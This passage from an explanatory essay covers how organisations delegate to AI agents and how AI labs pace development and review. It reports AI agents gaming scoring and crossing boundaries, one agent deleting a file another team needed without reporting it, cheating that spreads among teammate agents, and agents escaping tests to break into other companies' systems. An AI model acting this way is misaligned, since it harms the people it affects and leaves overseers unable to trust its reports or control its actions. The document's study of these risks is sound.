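Here *u*ᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation, *u*ᴿᵉᶠ is the reference recommendation and *u*ᴱˣᵉᶜ is what the organisation does. The weight α ranges from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the AI recommends settling a disputed bill at $8,000 and the firm's usual method gives $5,000, the payment is $5,600 at a weight of 0.2 and $7,100 at a weight of 0.7.

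The policy chooses α again at each decision. It keeps a running estimate of conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a market is calm or in crisis, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It then picks the weight with the best expected long-run result, after penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for the trouble of intervening. One further penalty equals α times a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

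BaR = *H*(1 + *D*)*C*

*H* measures how uncertain the current estimate is, *D* how sharply it has just changed, and *C* how much harm the likely conditions would do. The AI's stated confidence does not affect the weight unless something else changes with it, which is sensible because such statements can track accuracy poorly. A weakness of the formula is that when the estimate is completely certain, *H* is zero and so is the product, even if the estimate is wrong and the stakes are enormous.

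Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones:

- *Static delegation* gives the AI a fixed weight.
- *Confidence threshold* relies on how confident the AI reports itself to be.
- *Reliability-only delegation* looks only at the AI's past accuracy.
- *Bayesian shrinkage* pulls the decision towards the reference.
- *SR 11-7 style governance* imitates American bank regulators' guidance on managing the risk of models.

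All six worked from the same information in simulated investment markets, with 100 runs for each quality of AI. Higher scores are better.

| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Second best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Dixon's | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
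| High | Dixon's | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

Simple shrinkage scored best when the AI stayed poor, because there was nothing to learn and the best course was to return to the reference quickly. Dixon's policy scored best in the other three cases, but it was designed to maximise what the score rewards, including low exposure to a risky AI. On the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, its average rank tied with that of the confidence threshold.

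Dixon also replayed historical market data with saved AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. The replay tested only Dixon's policy, so it gives no evidence about the rivals. When the AI was unreliable, the policy gave it an average weight of 0.17 and achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.99, against 0.83 for following the AI alone. When the AI was highly reliable, the policy raised the weight only to 0.54, and this caution left it with a ratio of 0.39, against 1.56 for following the AI alone. In another replay, Dixon improved the AI's evidence step by step. The policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

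The case for Dixon's policy rests on simulations and replays, and no organisation has yet reported using it on live decisions. The policy also suits only decisions that allow a middle option, such as paying an amount between two recommendations. A firm can't partly dismiss an employee, and paying half of a forged invoice is still a loss. For yes-or-no decisions, the firm could use the evidence to change which cases the agent may decide alone. The wholesaler would probably do better to start with a few written triggers, which an auditor can check without solving an optimisation problem.

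### When the record stops applying

A record describes one model doing one task under one set of incentives. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much can depend on the model. Its test of reward hacking measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

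| Maker | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's highest rate is nearly eight times its lowest, so a firm that has had a good year with one Gemini model has learned little about another. The ranges of uncertainty are wide (from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank are unreliable, but they can't explain a gap between 8 and 63 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers. None of the rates predicts how often an agent would cheat when paying invoices.

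The wholesaler's mandate already lapses when the model changes, but the firm can rebuild the record for familiar cases by running the new model on 30,000 old invoices whose correct outcomes are known, without sending any money. At half a minute per invoice, ten copies of the agent would finish in about 25 hours. This test can't show how the new model would handle a fraud that nobody has tried yet, or one that the firm never noticed, so the new model should still begin with lower limits.

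The same model needs a new record when its task changes. Matching invoices to delivery notes is mostly comparison, whereas settling a dispute takes judgement, so 30,000 clean payments on matched invoices are very weak evidence of how well the agent would settle disputes. Incentives can change while the software stays the same. If the firm starts to judge its accounts staff by how many invoices they clear, they may rewrite the agent's instructions to favour speed. Raising the limit also puts the agent in conditions its record doesn't cover, because an agent that can pay $50,000 is a more attractive target for fraud than one that can pay $10,000.

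Adding other agents can matter as much as changing the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with nothing to copy, where the rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

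An agent's solo record is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team, and failures within a team are likely to cluster, which breaks the independence that the rule of three requires. Clustering also affects the triggers for narrowing limits. If the wholesaler's invoice-reading agent finds a way to fake a delivery match, the firm should block that payment, narrow the limits of every agent that could see the fake, and remove the fake from their shared records before restoring any of those limits.

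## Keeping review time when competitors move faster

A firm that starts every new AI model on low limits gives up some speed at each upgrade. Even managers who are certain that the caution is worth the delay may abandon it because they expect a competitor not to wait.

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same AI service, and each must decide whether to spend a month reviewing a new version before release. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

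| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If firm B reviews, firm A earns 8 by skipping review and 6 by reviewing. If B skips, A earns 3 by skipping and 2 by reviewing. Skipping is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it earns A more whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both firms skip and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither firm is reckless or underrates its own checks.

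A penalty of 3 for skipping reverses the result. A firm that skips now gets 5 if the other firm reviews and nothing if it doesn't, so each firm does better by reviewing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 2 would work if the regulator caught every firm that skipped. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5. A firm whose rival reviews would then still gain slightly by skipping (6.5 against 6), and the penalty would have to exceed 4 to prevent this.

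Firms that compete for years can sometimes keep reviewing without a regulator. Suppose each firm reviews until the other skips, then skips for good. A firm that skips first gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, so it does better to keep reviewing if it values the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the current one. If it could skip for four rounds before its rival noticed, that threshold would rise to about 80 per cent.

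### When rivalry is a poor excuse

Many firms that blame competition for dropping a check are not in this position. If a firm that skips review loses 3 in refunds and departing customers, those losses already act as the penalty. Speed may also win little business, as with the wholesaler, which gains hardly any customers by paying its suppliers four hours sooner. In that case the 8 in the table might be a 5 and the 2 a 4, and reviewing is again the better choice whatever competitors do.

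Customers punish errors only after they discover them, which can take years. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under pressure from a new Airbus model. The hurried schedule would have looked like a success for most of the decade, until two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The grounding that followed cost Boeing about $20 billion.

Before dropping a review, a firm should look for customers who left because of the delay. If it finds none, the pressure to move faster may come from the firm's own promises, as it did at the start-up that Perlow and colleagues studied.

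### Why AI laboratories are a hard case

AI laboratories have a better excuse than most organisations for cutting review time, because each lab's newest model helps to build the next one. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to optimise the chips it ran on, and that one of its changes increased text generation speed by more than 20 per cent.

A lab that keeps a new model out of its research during testing gives up that help. If the model makes research *s* times as fast and the lab holds it back for *w* days, the lab falls behind a rival that didn't wait by

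*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days

A 75-day wait puts the lab 25 days behind if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 50 days behind if it makes research three times as fast. The lab therefore falls furthest behind when the model is most capable, which is also when the lab has the most to check. A mistake may also harm people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders. For example, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026, they broke into other companies' systems.

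Labs sometimes pause training on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. The company called the pause "a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Both pauses followed an incident, and when nothing has gone wrong, routine checks are harder to defend to colleagues who are watching a rival.

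### The shortened tests of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of o3 had less than a week. People close to the company blamed competition. One GPT-4 tester recalled that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

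OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably saved a lot of time on tests that OpenAI already knew how to run, but it helps less with a danger that nobody has thought to test for, which the GPT-4 tester seems to have been describing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had relatively little time with o3.

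Google drew similar criticism that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report. The company answered that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model.

A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI revised the framework for its safety requirements. It can now adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those are real restrictions, but one competitor's carelessness can still lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

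### What the labs proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

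In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He followed this in November with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

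Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the labs. Under a defined procedure, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab would also have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

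Amodei aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human understanding or intervention. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

Lifland, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Using a forecasting model, his group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay postpones it by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from very wide ranges, but they suggest that restricting how a lab uses a new model postpones automation more than starting the next one late.

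On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without a penalty, the agreement would not change the payoffs in the table.

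### A speed limit needs a speedometer

Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the word fragment (or token) that actually came next in position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

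and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss, if the logarithm is natural. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction underlies most other progress in AI, which would make perplexity a good common measure. He expects powerful new capabilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants labs to agree on a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

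Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Labs measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses rewards to teach a model to solve problems and write code, so it misses whatever the model learns there. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

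| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the measure by changing their training to raise the loss without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose that letter appears in one token in 1,000, and a lab trains its model to predict those tokens so badly that each adds 27 to the total loss. The average loss then rises by 0.027, which is the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

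Kaplan also fears that limiting the first stage of training would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss per token is also hard to compare across labs because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word contributes 1.8 to the loss, a model that splits it into two tokens scores 0.9 per token and one that splits it into three scores 0.6, although they predicted the word equally well. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

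Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that and had acknowledged that the measure ignores later training. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, a test of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful as part of a larger system, and harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

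A threshold for the computing power used in training, like the 10²⁶ operations in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, could miss some of the strongest models. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Most of these measures depend on information that only the lab has. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its engineers began using the model for research on day 10 of a 60-day wait. Kaplan and Amodei therefore both want independent assessors inside the labs.

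Anthropic described its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic compares to that of examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

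How much these powers matter depends on how the companies use them. A redaction that hides a customer's name does no harm, but one that hides how often a safeguard failed could make a report worthless. A month's delay could mean the findings appear after the model is released. Assessors could guard against both by stating in each report how much and what kind of material the company removed, and how long it asked them to wait. An agreed scope is harder to correct for, because readers can't judge a problem that nobody was allowed to examine.

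The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the labs look somewhat stronger than it is. An examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish. In the table's terms, assessors raise the chance that someone notices a skipped review but add no penalty beyond embarrassment. Even legal powers don't guarantee candour. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

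### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. A large lab can easily afford risk assessments and licensed testers that might ruin a start-up. From a very different position, Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

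The charge of self-interest is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Compulsory testing has a fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms unless the law exempts them. The waiting period mainly burdens the company with the most capable model and gives its competitors time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Still, a government that adopts the plan should not let the leading labs decide which models count as "significantly" more capable.

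Delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The waiting period limits this harm because it restricts only the use of a model to build stronger ones. A hospital could use the new model at once, though it would wait longer for the next one.

The most difficult objection is that some rivals won't take part. A US law could remove the dilemma among American labs by binding them all, but it would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and believes the lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to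 negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows. If a few months per model is enough, the United States can wait alone without falling behind. If it takes a decade, no realistic lead would be long enough, and only an agreement would help.

Any agreement would need checks, since a lab could get around a waiting period, for example by releasing a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's two-month estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research, which leaves less room for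 argument about capabilities but still requires someone to inspect the computers.

### The military race for speed

Armed forces have an even stronger reason than companies to fear being slow. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that defending without AI against opponents who use it at machine speed is "an invitation to disaster". It argued that unaided people could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks. That is clearly right for some defences. A missile flying just above the sea may give a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, and since the 1980s navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically.

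The argument is weaker for decisions that could start or widen a war. If both sides delegate them to fast systems, one side's false alarm may provoke a real response from the other before anyone has checked it. The flash crash of 2010 eased after an exchange paused trading for five seconds, but no equivalent authority can pause two opposing armies. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though one wargame is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

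In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

If both sides skipping review would probably cause an accidental war, the payoff for that outcome might be −100 instead of 3. Skipping is then no longer dominant, because a side that expects its opponent to skip does better to keep its own checks and accept the 2. But each side still gains by being the only one to skip, so each may gamble that the other will keep its checks. And if a slow army would be destroyed, the 2 should be far lower, and the pressure to skip returns. Planners therefore need to judge, for each kind of decision, whether defeat through delay or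 accidental war is the greater danger.

Rivals can sometimes agree not to leave a decision to machines. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify that the other does so, but each has its own reason to comply, because a false alarm from its own machine could lead to its destruction.

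A country can also give its leaders more time to decide instead of shortening the review. If its nuclear-armed submarines would survive a first strike, its leaders can wait for confirmation of an attack because they could still retaliate afterwards.
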